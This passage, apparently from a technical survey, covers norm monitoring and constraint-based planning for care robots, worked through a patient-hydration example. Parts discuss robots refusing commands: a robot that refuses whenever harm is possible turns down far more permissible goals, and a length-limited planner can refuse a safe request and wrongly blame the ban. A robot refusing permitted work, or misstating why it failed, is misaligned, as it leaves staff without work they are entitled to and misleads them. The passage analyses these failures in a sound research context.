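For prohibitions, they replace what the norm forbids with its inner approximation, so the camera's new norm forbids only speeds above 70. For obligations, they replace what the norm requires with its outer approximation, so an obligation to drive at 60 becomes an obligation to drive at 60 or 70. (The paper's worked example prints speeds above 70 here, which contradicts its own definition.) They also adjust the condition and the deadline so that anyone who violates the new norm has violated the old one. The monitor therefore misses some violations but never reports a false one. They prove that any other replacement that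 avoids false reports misses at least as many violations.

The method suits the hydration example. Suppose a robot can see the nil-by-mouth sign and the drip but can't tell whether the patient drinks.

| The robot sees | W in the states that fit | Verdict on "W must be false" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nil by mouth, drip | false | obeyed |
| nil by mouth, no drip | true | violated |
| allowed to drink, drip | false | obeyed |
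| allowed to drink, no drip | true or false | undetermined |

The inner approximation of W is N ∧ ¬L, and the outer approximation is ¬L. If a robot raises the alarm on N ∧ ¬L, every alarm is correct, but the robot misses every patient who has no drip and is allowed to drink but doesn't. If it raises the alarm on ¬L instead, it misses nobody, but in a care home, where few residents have a drip, it would raise the alarm about almost everyone.

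Alechina and colleagues chose the inner approximation for prohibitions so that agents are never "punished unfairly". When the patient is vulnerable, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so the outer approximation is the safer starting point. If it produces too many alarms, the robot needs to observe something else, such as whether the level in the patient's glass has gone down.

Computing the approximations can take a long time. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and each extra question doubles the number. Alechina and colleagues show that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, assuming a hypothesis that cryptographers commonly rely on. They compare the problem with interpolation, where one formula implies another and the task is to find a third that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Under the hypothesis,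 some of these third formulas are exponentially long, and approximating norms is at least as hard as finding them. A designer can do this work before the robot starts, and checking the finished norm is fast.

This method doesn't help when a proof search runs forever. Its norms are propositional, so the question of termination doesn't arise there. It also depends on entailment, since a combination of answers belongs to the inner approximation only if it entails φ under the domain rules. A robot whose entailment test never finishes could not compute the approximation.

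Squeezing a condition between two simpler ones might still help with slow tests. Suppose the designer finds two conditions that can be tested quickly, a stronger one that implies the forbidden condition and a weaker one that the forbidden condition implies. A goal that entails the stronger condition also entails the forbidden one, and a goal that does not entail the weaker condition does not entail the forbidden one either. Only goals that entail the weaker condition but not the stronger one would need the slow test. This would be a new use of the idea, which Alechina and colleagues do not propose.

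### Facts that go out of date or may be wrong

A robot's knowledge of a ward also goes out of date when it stops observing the ward. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) describes a monitor that chooses its sensors within a budget and treats everything else as unknown. In the paper's example, a smart home has a rule against opening a window while the air conditioning is on. The air conditioning sensor costs 5 and the window sensor costs 1, so the owner can't afford both on a budget of 5. With only the window sensor, the monitor can detect that somebody opened the window but may not be able to determine whether that broke the rule.

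Criado's monitor starts with full knowledge and keeps a fact only as long as no unobserved action could have changed it. If a robot sees a running drip and leaves the room, L immediately becomes unknown, because a nurse could disconnect the drip while the robot is away. Under the STRIPS assumption, a planner would treat the drip as still connected. The robot should therefore look again before it relies on L.

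Criado assumes that whatever the sensors report is correct. Robots that use a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, can't assume this. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) say that robots usually accept each "yes" or "no" from the model and plan as if the resulting state were certain. Azran and Keren instead use the model's probabilities, with a separate value for facts that can't be judged from the image, such as whether a shelf behind a closed fridge door is clear.

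Their program first treats the facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities. It then removes the states that the rules exclude, and keeps the most likely remaining states until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the patient is allowed to drink, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that she is drinking and 0.9 that her drip is connected:

| State | Probability | W |
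| --- | --- | --- |
| drinking, drip | 0.63 | false |
| not drinking, drip | 0.27 | false |
| drinking, no drip | 0.07 | false |
| not drinking, no drip | 0.03 | true |

A robot that plans from the single most likely state may disconnect the drip because it assumes the patient is drinking. With a threshold of 0.85, the program keeps the first two states, and disconnecting the drip would make W true in the second. The robot therefore has to give her water first or leave the drip in. Azran and Keren report that planning from such a set of states made plans safer and more successful.

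The threshold still leaves out the 3% chance that the patient is already without fluid. If the harm is severe, 3% may be too much to ignore, and the designer would have to raise the threshold above 0.97 to include that possibility. Azran and Keren also warn that the threshold matches the real chance of including the true state only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

### Detecting dehydration

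Forbidding dehydration itself instead of W requires a definition of it, but Pourhassan, Funk and colleagues (2026) write in *Diagnostic performance of calculated serum osmolarity versus clinical impression for identifying dehydration* that no definition is universally accepted. The most common form in older people is low-intake dehydration. *Prevalence of low-intake dehydration in hospitalised older adults* describes it as the result of drinking too little, which reduces body fluid and makes it more concentrated. The standard blood test, serum osmolality, measures this concentration, with 300 as the threshold.

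This threshold does not cover every kind of fluid loss. People who bleed, vomit or have diarrhoea lose salt along with water, which doctors call volume depletion, so their blood may not become more concentrated. A robot whose forbidden condition is "osmolality above 300" could report that such a patient is fine.

Dehydration is common and serious enough to be worth detecting. According to the same review, between a quarter and a third of older people have low-intake dehydration when they enter hospital. In one study the review covers, patients who were dehydrated on admission were six times as likely to die in hospital as the others.

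A robot can't measure osmolality by looking at someone, but it could check many of the signs that carers use. It could photograph sunken eyes or cracked lips, take a pulse or temperature, and ask whether the person feels thirsty or tired. *Signs and symptoms of low-intake dehydration do not work* (2019) compared 49 such signs with blood tests in 188 residents of British care homes, whose average age was almost 86. A fifth of them were dehydrated and another 28% were close to it. None of the signs met the study's standard, which was to correctly classify more than 70% of the dehydrated residents and more than 70% of the others, or to meet a similar threshold for continuous measurements.

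A sign that only just met this standard would make a poor alarm. If 20 of 100 residents are dehydrated, a sign that is right for 70% of the dehydrated residents and 70% of the others would flag 14 of the 20 and miss 6. It would also flag 24 of the other 80, so most of its alarms would be false.

The same paper summarises a review of 67 signs in older people by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Only three showed any accuracy in individual studies: fatigue, the body's electrical resistance, and missing drinks between meals. Other studies found the same three much less accurate. A robot that brings the drinks could easily record when someone misses one.

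Newer technology has not yet solved the problem. *Patient-level evaluation of smartwatch-based pain and dehydration detection in nursing home residents* reports limited performance in detecting dehydration. The researchers compared the watch with a score based on clinical signs, not with a blood test, so errors in the watch, the score or both may explain the result. Saliva testing is another option, but *Hydration Strategies in Older Adults* notes that a recent drink can distort the result and that the method needs more research.

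A robot with access to medical records could check for dehydration using routine blood results. A standard formula estimates the concentration of the blood from sodium, potassium, glucose and urea. Pourhassan and colleagues compared this estimate with doctors' judgements of 455 older hospital patients. The doctors considered 105 patients (23%) dehydrated and the formula flagged 172 (38%), but only 51 patients were in both groups.

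It isn't clear whether the doctors or the formula was wrong. The doctors were looking for any significant lack of fluid, not only the kind caused by low intake, and they relied partly on physical signs. The formula also gives high values when a patient's blood sugar is high, whether or not she lacks fluid. A robot that learned to reproduce either verdict would often contradict the other.

In *Diagnosing dehydration in the nursing home*, experts from nine countries decided against serum osmolality because many nursing homes can't get blood tests easily. They chose a combination of medical history, physical signs and other blood tests, although they knew researchers dispute the accuracy of the signs.

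In the terms of Alechina, Dastani and Logan, a robot that sees only physical signs is an extremely imperfect monitor of dehydration, because no combination of signs guarantees either that a patient is dehydrated or that she isn't. The inner approximation of "she is dehydrated" is therefore never true, and the outer approximation is always true. The researchers who tested the 49 signs in effect recommend the outer approximation. Where nobody has done a blood test, they advise carers to assume that every care home resident is at increased risk, and to make sure that residents receive enough drinks and drink them.

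A robot can check drips and cups, which is a reason to forbid W rather than dehydration. But keeping W false does not guarantee that a patient is hydrated. *Detection of low urine output by measuring urinary biomarkers* reports that a group of older patients drank 1.2 litres a day on average, half the recommended amount, whether or not their blood was too concentrated. All of them were drinking, so W would have been false for the dehydrated patients too.

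A designer could replace "she drinks" with a minimum daily amount. The review of hospital patients treats 2 litres a day for men and 1.6 for women as adequate, but Pourhassan and colleagues write that the best amount for older people is not well established. Whatever the minimum, the robot would be monitoring how much the patient drinks, and it would still need a blood test to find out whether that is enough for her.

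## Forbidden states on the way to the goal and after it

The entailment test covers only the moment when the robot achieves its goal, so a goal can pass even though every plan for it goes through a forbidden state. Suppose a patient is nil by mouth, her drip bag is nearly empty, and a nurse asks the robot to connect a new bag. This robot can connect a drip, but it has to disconnect the old bag first. Let B mean that the new bag is connected. A patient with a connected bag has a drip, which gives the rule B → L. The goal B therefore entails ¬W (the patient is not without fluid), and the test returns its best verdict, "safe with respect to W". The shortest plan has two actions:

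| Moment | L (drip connected) | B (new bag connected) | W (without fluid) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | yes | no | no |
| after "disconnect the drip" | no | no | yes |
| after "connect the new bag" | yes | yes | no |

Longer plans have the same gap, because the robot can connect the new bag only while no drip is connected, and a fasting patient can't drink in the meantime.

Harm can also come after the robot reaches its goal. A robot might settle a patient for the night without passing through any forbidden state and return to its charger, and the patient might then become dehydrated before morning.

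### Constraints on every state of a plan

Earlier versions of PDDL checked a goal only in the plan's final state. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) added constraints on the whole sequence of states to the language. A plan satisfies the constraint "always ¬W" if W is false in every state from the first to the last. The designer can attach a constraint to a single problem or to the domain description, which Gerevini and Long suggest for safety conditions and operating rules that every plan must respect.

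Under "always ¬W", the robot has no valid plan for changing a fasting patient's bag. A nurse would probably find this too strict, since a two-minute gap does not harm the patient. PDDL3 also has a milder constraint, "always-within", which requires that whenever one condition is true, another becomes true within a given time. In plans without durations, the limit counts steps. The designer could require that whenever W is true, it is false again within one step, which would make the bag change valid. This also covers the instruction that the drip may come out for a few minutes but must go back in, which Weld and Etzioni's constraints could not express. But the constraint applies to each gap separately, so a plan that repeatedly disconnects and reconnects the drip would satisfy it.

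Another option is to make the constraint a preference, which the planner can violate at a penalty. In PDDL3, the penalty depends only on whether the plan violates the preference, not on how badly. Once a plan has to break "always ¬W" for a bag change, leaving the patient without fluid for the rest of the plan adds nothing to the penalty.

### State constraints as implicit preconditions

A planner can enforce an "always" constraint by ruling out any action that would lead to a state violating it. *Planning with State Constraints and its Application to Combined Task and Motion Planning* (Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner, 2015) takes this approach, so the constraint works as a precondition without having to be written into each action.

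They distinguish a state constraint from a state invariant, which is a formula that a program can prove true in every reachable state. In the hydration example, N → ¬D is an invariant because the actions never make a fasting patient drink. The formula ¬W is a constraint because the robot's actions could make W true if the planner did not prevent it.

Their planner uses the constraints both to block bad steps and to estimate how far each state is from the goal, which guides the search. In one test, nine missionaries and nine cannibals had to cross between ten places by boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The planner found a 49-step plan in 80 seconds.

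Many planners do not accept constraints. For these, a separate program can regress the constraint through each action and add the result to the action's preconditions. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) show how to do this without first writing out every action for every combination of objects. In their example, a robot can pick up any tower of two blocks. With 100 blocks, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible towers, and older programs would produce a separate version of the action for each one. One of their two methods instead regresses the constraint through the general description of the action.

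None of these methods covers what happens during an action. If the designer describes the bag change as one action with the effect B, the state without a drip disappears from the model and the planner accepts the plan, even though the robot and the patient do the same things as before. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues faced this problem because their robot carries objects past obstacles. An object that moved across the room in one action could pass through a wall, so they let objects move only one grid cell or turn only 45 degrees at a time. A designer who forbids W must similarly choose which actions to divide, and that choice can determine whether the robot may change the bag.

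### Finding a plan with a constraint solver

The planner that Jackson and colleagues connected to DIARC turns the whole planning problem into one formula, which includes the requirement that the context and the forbidden condition are never both true at any step *k*. To do this, such a planner makes a separate copy of every fact for every step. L⟨0⟩ means that a drip is connected at the start, and L⟨1⟩ means that one is connected after the first action. For the fasting patient and a plan of two steps, the formula would contain:

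- the starting facts N⟨0⟩, ¬D⟨0⟩, L⟨0⟩ and ¬B⟨0⟩;
- the preconditions and effects of each action the robot might take at each step, and the requirement that other basic facts keep their values;
- the domain rules, once for each step;
- the goal, B⟨2⟩;
- the ban, as ¬W⟨0⟩, ¬W⟨1⟩ and ¬W⟨2⟩.

Without the ban, the solver can satisfy every constraint by choosing "disconnect the drip" and then "connect the new bag", and the planner returns those actions as the plan. With the ban, the solver finds no solution, and the planner returns an unsatisfiable core. The core would include the goal, the precondition for connecting the new bag, the fact that the patient is fasting, and the ban on W. From these, the robot could explain to the nurse that it can't connect the new bag without removing the old one, which would leave a fasting patient without fluid.

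Jackson and colleagues encode obligations in the same way. If x is obligatory in context C, then C may never be true at a step where x is false. This leaves the robot no time to comply. For example, if the robot must offer water to any patient who is without fluid, it must have made the offer by the first step at which the patient is without fluid. An "always-within" constraint would express the duty better, because it would give the robot a few steps to make the offer.

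### Why failing to find a plan proves little

The solver's formula covers a fixed number of steps, so an unsatisfiable core shows only that no plan of that length exists. Suppose the patient with the nearly empty bag is allowed to drink but isn't drinking. Changing her bag without making W true takes three steps: give her water, disconnect the drip and connect the new bag. A planner that stopped at two steps would refuse this safe request. Its core would probably include the ban on W, and the nurse would hear that the ban was the obstacle when it was actually the limit on the plan's length.

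A planner can increase the length and try again, but it needs a limit. One possible limit is the number of states minus one, because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. The facts N, D, L and B, with the rules N → ¬D and B → L, allow nine states, so a shortest plan has at most eight steps. If the solver fails at every length from zero to eight, no plan exists. With fifty yes-or-no facts, this limit is more than a quadrillion steps.

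Sometimes a proof can rule out plans of every length. In every plan, no drip is connected just before the robot connects the new bag. If the patient is nil by mouth and the robot can't end the fast, she isn't drinking at that moment either, so W is true and every plan for her is ruled out. A similar argument supports the washroom refusal in Jackson and colleagues' test, as long as the robot stays in the washroom, because it can't report the occupants without taking a picture there.

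A problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. This is partly why deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even in classical planning. Looking only for short plans is thought to be easier, since deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete when the limit on steps is no greater than the length of the problem's description. "Always" constraints do not put planning into a harder complexity class, since a program can turn them into preconditions.

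A time limit has the same drawback as a length limit. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues gave their planner 30 minutes for each problem in which a robot had to move objects out of its way. It found plans of 41 and 59 steps for problems with four and five objects on a coarse 10 × 10 grid, but ran out of time on every problem of that size on 30 × 30 and 50 × 50 grids. The tasks were probably still possible on the finer grids, but the search was too large to finish in time. A robot that runs out of time should therefore tell the nurse that it has found no safe plan, not that none exists.

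### A photograph in the next room

Jackson and colleagues' washroom test checked the planner's reasoning but not how the ban operates over a working day. A place-recognition program located the robot from recorded laser scans. The robot carried out none of its plans, partly because the researchers wanted to avoid student gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The ban was on an action, taking pictures in the washroom, but PDDL3 constraints apply only to states. Gerevini and Long saw value in constraints on actions but chose to leave them out. DIARC solves this by automatically adding an effect to every action that records that it was done. Taking a picture makes the fact "did-takepicture" true, and the ban requires that this fact and "in the washroom" are never true together.

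Under the STRIPS assumption, "did-takepicture" stays true until some action makes it false. Regressing the ban through two actions shows what follows:

| Action | True afterwards | Precondition the ban adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take a picture | did-takepicture | the robot is not in the washroom |
| go to the washroom | in the washroom | the robot has never taken a picture |

The designer wanted only the first precondition. The second prevents a robot that has taken a picture in the lab from entering the washroom, even to deliver towels. If someone wheels it in anyway, it starts in a forbidden state and has no valid plan, not even for leaving.

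A lasting "did" fact can also make the robot fail at its task. Once the robot has reported the occupants of the corridor, "did report occupants" stays true, so in the lab it could count the same goal as already achieved and do nothing. It could also use its picture of the corridor to report on the lab, because the report requires only that the robot has taken a picture.

The test could not reveal these problems because the robot never took a picture. The Goal Manager sends the planner new starting conditions with each request, so the facts may well disappear between requests, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they do. New starting conditions would not help if a single plan covered two rooms.

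The easiest repair is to give "take a picture" the precondition that the robot is not in the washroom. The designer could also record the room in the fact and forbid only "did take a picture in the washroom". Taking a picture in the lab would then not restrict where the robot may go.

In *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022) instead let designers constrain actions directly. They point out that when two actions with the same effects lead through exactly the same states, no constraint on those states can allow one action and forbid the other. In their system, an "always" constraint lists the actions that a plan may contain, and a program deletes all the others before planning starts.

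Their "sometime-before" constraint suits the rule that the robot must get permission before giving pain medication. If the robot gives medication in a plan, the constraint requires it to have gotten permission at an earlier step. The program tracks this with an extra fact that becomes true when the robot gets permission and stays true for the rest of the plan. One permission in the morning would therefore cover every dose in that plan, so a designer who wants the robot to ask each time needs a stricter rule.

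### Refusing a command without planning ahead

DIARC could refuse commands before it had this planner. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts a command: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate a norm. In their system, the robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and is not permitted to refuse. It may refuse anything that could harm someone or the robot itself.

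They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table. When the operator told it to walk forward, it began the task but stopped when its sonar detected no support ahead, and it gave this as its reason. When the operator repeated the command, the robot had already detected the edge, so it refused at once because walking was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it. The rule about edges allows exceptions, and the robot treated the promise as one and walked. It could not check whether the operator was telling the truth.

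A robot that refuses whenever harm is possible is much more cautious than one that refuses only when a goal entails harm. In the original hydration example, the cautious robot would refuse 48 of the 63 achievable goals rather than 3. Briggs and Scheutz's robot was less restrictive in practice, because it recognised a danger only if someone had written a rule for it, such as the one about edges.

Jackson and colleagues criticise the earlier system for considering only the immediate action. If told to report the washroom's occupants, the robot would first make a noise to get their attention, which breaks no rule. It would discover the conflict only when it was about to take the picture, after needlessly disturbing everyone. A robot with a planner can refuse before it starts.

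The planner's core could also make the refusal clearer. Jackson and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot that did not respond clearly to an immoral command could mislead people about its intentions and weaken their own sense of the norm. They left turning a core into a polite sentence for future work. A later overview, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, still calls the refusal dialogues that robots can conduct "rudimentary".

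### Harm after the robot has finished

A robot sometimes needs to check for forbidden states beyond the goal. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), Scheutz imagines a preschooler who tells a robot to throw a ball out of the window. The robot achieves the goal as soon as the ball is outside. The ball might then land harmlessly in the yard, or land in a busy street and make a driver swerve.

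The same can happen just because time passes, even if the robot does nothing wrong. Suppose a patient loses 0.1 litres of fluid an hour, and the forbidden condition is a deficit of 1.0 litre or more. (These figures are invented and are not medical advice.) Her deficit is zero at hour 0. The robot's goal is to settle her for the night. It does this at hour 2, and the next visit is at hour 14.

| Hour | Event | Deficit if she drinks nothing |
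| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | the robot starts its task | 0.0 litres |
| 2 | the robot achieves its goal | 0.2 litres |
| 10 | she reaches the limit | 1.0 litre |
| 14 | the next visit begins | 1.4 litres |

The goal does not entail a deficit of 1.0 litre, and her deficit never exceeds 0.2 litres during the plan. But if nobody gives her water after the plan ends, she reaches the 1.0-litre limit four hours before anyone comes. An "always" constraint would not catch this either, because it applies only up to the plan's final state.

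If the robot takes an hour to bring her water, it must start before hour 9. If it started at hour 9, the water would arrive just as her deficit reached 1.0 litre.

Bringing the water as soon as she is settled would also be a mistake. It would arrive at hour 3 and could at best reduce her deficit to zero, assuming her body can't store the extra. She would reach the limit again at hour 13, an hour before the visit. A single delivery therefore has to start after hour 3 and before hour 9, and she has to drink more than 0.4 litres. If hour 0 is 6 p.m., the robot has to set off between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. and may have to wake her. The staff could avoid this by having the robot give her enough water at hour 3 and making the next visit before hour 13.

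The designer can make a planner account for the night by adding "the next visit has begun" to the goal. PDDL allows facts that become true at a set time whatever the robot does, so this one would become true at hour 14. The plan would have to last until then, and an "always" constraint would cover the hours in between. This needs a planner that can represent time and quantities, which a classical planner cannot. Somebody also has to know when the next visit will be.

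### States from which harm is unavoidable

When a plan has no fixed end, a program can work backward from the forbidden states to find other states it must avoid. The method comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as production lines. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. In one of the theory's standard problems, the supervisor must keep a system out of a set of forbidden states and out of any state from which uncontrollable events alone could lead to a forbidden one.

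To find these states for a robot, a program starts with a list of the forbidden states and works backward in rounds, as Alechina and colleagues do for their guard. Their method adds a state only if every possible next step leads to a state on the list. The robot's program adds a state if, whatever the robot does next, at least one other event could lead to a state on the list. When a round adds nothing new, the list has reached a fixed point and contains every state from which the robot can't guarantee that it will prevent the harm.

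If the patient's night is divided into one-hour steps, the list starts with every state in which her deficit is at least 1.0 litre. If the deficit is 0.9 and the water has not arrived, it will reach 1.0 an hour later even if the robot sets off at once, so the program adds this state. If the deficit is 0.8, the robot can still set off and arrive when it is 0.9, so the program leaves this state off, and the list is complete. The last safe start is therefore at hour 8, and shorter steps would move it closer to hour 9. If the delivery took three hours, the program would add deficits of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three rounds, and the robot would have to start before hour 7.

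The robot can't stop time, but it can act before the time limit. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) describes how timed versions of the theory treat the passage of time as uncontrollable unless a "forcible" event is available, meaning one the supervisor can make happen before time moves on. Bringing water is a forcible event until it is too late for the robot to arrive before the limit.

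The designer can then give the list to the planner as an additional state constraint, so that the robot would avoid a deficit of 0.9 litres without water just as it avoids a deficit of 1.0 litres. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues mention a similar use of constraints to mark conditions that, once true, make the goal unreachable.

Whether a state belongs on the list depends on what the robot can still do. If it shuts down at hour 2 and starts again at hour 14, the patient will lose another 1.2 litres in between, so she will reach the limit even if her deficit was zero when it shut down. In that case, every state in which the robot has just finished its task is on the list. The same task is harmless if the robot stays on and brings her water during the night.

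The list also depends on what the designer assumes about the patient. Drinking is her choice, so strictly it is an uncontrollable event. If she might refuse every time, no action by the robot guarantees that she stays below the limit, and even the state at hour 0 is on the list. Unless the designer assumes that she drinks what the robot brings, the requirement has to be something the robot controls, such as offering her water in time and calling a nurse if she refuses.

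Preparing the list is practical only for small models. Deciding whether the robot has a safe strategy is EXPTIME-complete when other events can interfere and the designer describes the problem with facts instead of listing the states. Any program that always gives the right answer therefore needs exponential time on some problems.

### Maintenance goals

Settling the patient is an achievement goal, so the robot can stop pursuing it at hour 2. The robot still has to keep her deficit below 1.0 litre after it has finished everything else, because that is a maintenance goal.

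The simplest way to pursue a maintenance goal is to wait until the condition fails and then repair it. For this patient, the robot would set off at hour 10 and arrive at hour 11, when her deficit would already be 1.1 litres. To keep the condition true throughout, the robot has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. The maintenance goal therefore produces a new achievement goal, "she has had water", with a deadline.

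The robot has to update the deadline when the facts change. If she drinks 0.3 litres at hour 4, her deficit falls to 0.1 litres and she won't reach the limit until hour 13, so the robot can wait until just before hour 12. If a fever doubles her losses from hour 2, she reaches the limit at hour 6, so the robot must start before hour 5, and a reminder set for hour 8 would come too late.

Several maintenance goals can compete for the same robot. Suppose two patients both reach the limit at hour 10 and each needs a separate one-hour delivery. The robot must start the first delivery before hour 8. At hour 8.5, it could still reach either patient in time, but not both. Separate lists for each patient would not show this conflict, so the program has to prepare one list for the whole ward. With ten such patients, the first delivery would have to start before hour 0, so a single robot that carries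 one drink at a time could not keep them all below the limit.

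## Writing the forbidden conditions and the domain rules

The planners and tests described so far start from a finished formula, such as "always ¬W", where W means that the patient is without fluid. A nurse starts from a sentence, such as "keep the patient hydrated". To get from one to the other, somebody has to decide four things:

1. Which facts to use. A robot can't see hydration, so the example uses drinking (D), the drip (L) and being nil by mouth (N).
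2. Which combination of those facts is bad. Here it is "not drinking and no drip".
3. Which domain rules connect the facts. These are W ↔ (¬D ∧ ¬L) and N → ¬D, and a missing rule can let a harmful goal through.
4. When the condition applies, for example always, at least once or within ten minutes.

Temporal logic writes G for "always" and F for "eventually", so the finished requirement is G ¬W.

### Two plausible mistranslations

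Suppose the designer chooses the fact "a cup is beside the bed" (C), because a camera can detect a cup, and writes G C, "C always holds". A nurse then asks for a patient's running drip to be removed. The patient is allowed to drink but isn't drinking, and her cup is in place. Another designer chooses the right fact but the wrong timing, and writes F D, "the patient drinks at least once". A nurse then asks the robot to start a fast for a second patient, who is drinking and has no drip.

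| Requirement as written | Plan | Why the plan satisfies it | W afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G C | disconnect the drip | the cup never moves | true |
| F D | start a fast | she was drinking at the start | true |

Under G ¬W, the planner would have given the first patient water before disconnecting her drip, and it would have found no plan for the second patient unless the robot could connect a drip. The wrong formulas don't require either outcome. Regressing C through "disconnect the drip" gives C again, so the action gets no extra precondition.

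A formula that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too weak. If the designer wrote G D, meaning that the patient is always drinking, the robot would have no valid plan for any patient who is nil by mouth, even one with a drip, and staff would complain within a day. If a formula about cups were too weak and allowed a harmful plan, staff might never connect the plan with the formula.

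The sentence can also have two readings. "Call a nurse if she refuses water or the drip is out and she is fasting" might or might not require a call when a patient who isn't fasting refuses water. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that if a translator ignores such ambiguity, its formula may not express the intended requirement.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2, though newer models may do better. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and using a badly formulated basic fact (29 cases), which is the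 mistake with the cup. In 18 cases, the formula lacked an expected temporal operator.

In another 23 cases, the formula could be true while somebody was breaking the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models often wrote the "if" in the wrong direction. The same mistake is easy to make on a ward. Take the requirement "the robot may disconnect the drip, except when she is not drinking", and let A mean that the robot is allowed to disconnect it:

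| She is drinking (D) | Allowed (A) | D → A | A → D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | true |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | true | true |

The requirement excludes the third row, but D → A is true there because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. D → A therefore expresses the permission but omits the prohibition, A → D.

### Writing rules by hand

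Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, leave all of this to the designer. Their robot, which might deliver blood in a hospital, has values such as "do not harm humans" and "do not leave doors open". The designer writes each value as a temporal-logic formula and sorts the formulas into ranked sets. A lower set matters only when the higher sets don't decide between two plans. Ranking is necessary because some sets of values conflict from every starting state, given the actions the robot has, and others conflict whatever actions it has.

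Writing even a few rules can take many people. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the process for ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and calls for help after a fall. The developers first list what the robot can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users then agree on principles, and choose something the robot can check to stand for each one. For autonomy, they chose whether the user assents to a call for help. Only then do they write rules, of which these are two:

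- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Each rule is reasonable, but together they can be impossible to obey. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by minute 3, but the second forbids one until minute 4. A program found this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs. Three rules make only 3 pairs, but fifty make 1,225, too many for people to check reliably by eye. One repair is to shorten the ban to a minute, but the stakeholders have to agree, and the process may return to an earlier stage.

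*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents an editor that checks whether a whole set of rules contains conflicts, fails to prevent some undesirable behaviour, or is too restrictive. The second check could expose the flaw in the rule about the cup. If the ward had separately listed "she is without fluid" as a concern, the program would find a case in which the cup is in place and she has no fluid. Somebody would still have to define "without fluid" correctly. The check is most useful when different people write the rules and the concerns, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

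### Principles2Plan

A language model could do some of this work. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a person and a model write the rules together, with examples from elderly care, autonomous driving and firefighting.

The expert supplies the planning problem in PDDL, including the robot's actions and their effects. The expert also describes the starting situation and any assumptions, and names general principles such as beneficence or privacy. The model generates specific rules in English, with an explanation for each. Each rule has features that mark what is ethically good or bad about it, such as dishonesty.

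The person can then add, delete or rewrite rules, and gives each feature a weight from 1 to 5. The model turns the result into code in an extended version of PDDL, which the person also reviews. A program converts this code into ordinary PDDL with action costs and passes it to Fast Downward, a standard planner. The person sees the plan next to the one the planner would have produced without the rules.

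The planner therefore receives a set of costs, and a cost is weaker than a ban. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) shows the difference with a robot that patrols a warehouse and should not enter a space that a person occupies. In one small example, going around the person costs 4 and going through the person's space costs 2 plus a penalty. The robot goes through when the penalty is 1 and around when it is 3. On a map with a long detour, the penalty had to exceed 8 before the robot avoided people, so a penalty of 5 would protect people in the small example but not on that map. If the designer writes the norm as a ban, the planner rejects moves into occupied spaces however long the detour is.

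The same could happen to W, even if the expert gives it the highest weight. Principles2Plan therefore suits requirements that people are willing to trade off, such as not waking a patient unnecessarily, and W would need a separate ban.

The evidence for the method comes from an earlier study by the same researchers. According to their group's page, *Machine Ethics*, the study covered nine scenarios in three domains, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". The generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of sentence similarity, where 1 means identical. This score can't establish that a rule is right, because sentences with different meanings can be similar, such as "she always has fluid" and "she has had fluid". Zhong and colleagues describe the results as "not exceptional" but promising.

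Much depends on the person's review, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how often users caught a bad rule. In an older experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a temporal-logic specification would guarantee that one team won a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that it would, that it would still allow a loss, or that no plan could meet it, and they were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Putting the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were also especially likely to be overconfident.

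Reviewers in Principles2Plan have an easier job in one respect, because they see the rules in English first and can compare two finished plans. But each comparison covers only one starting state, so the plans for a patient who is drinking might look fine even though a bad rule would affect the plan for the next patient.

### Misunderstanding a requirement and failing to plan for it

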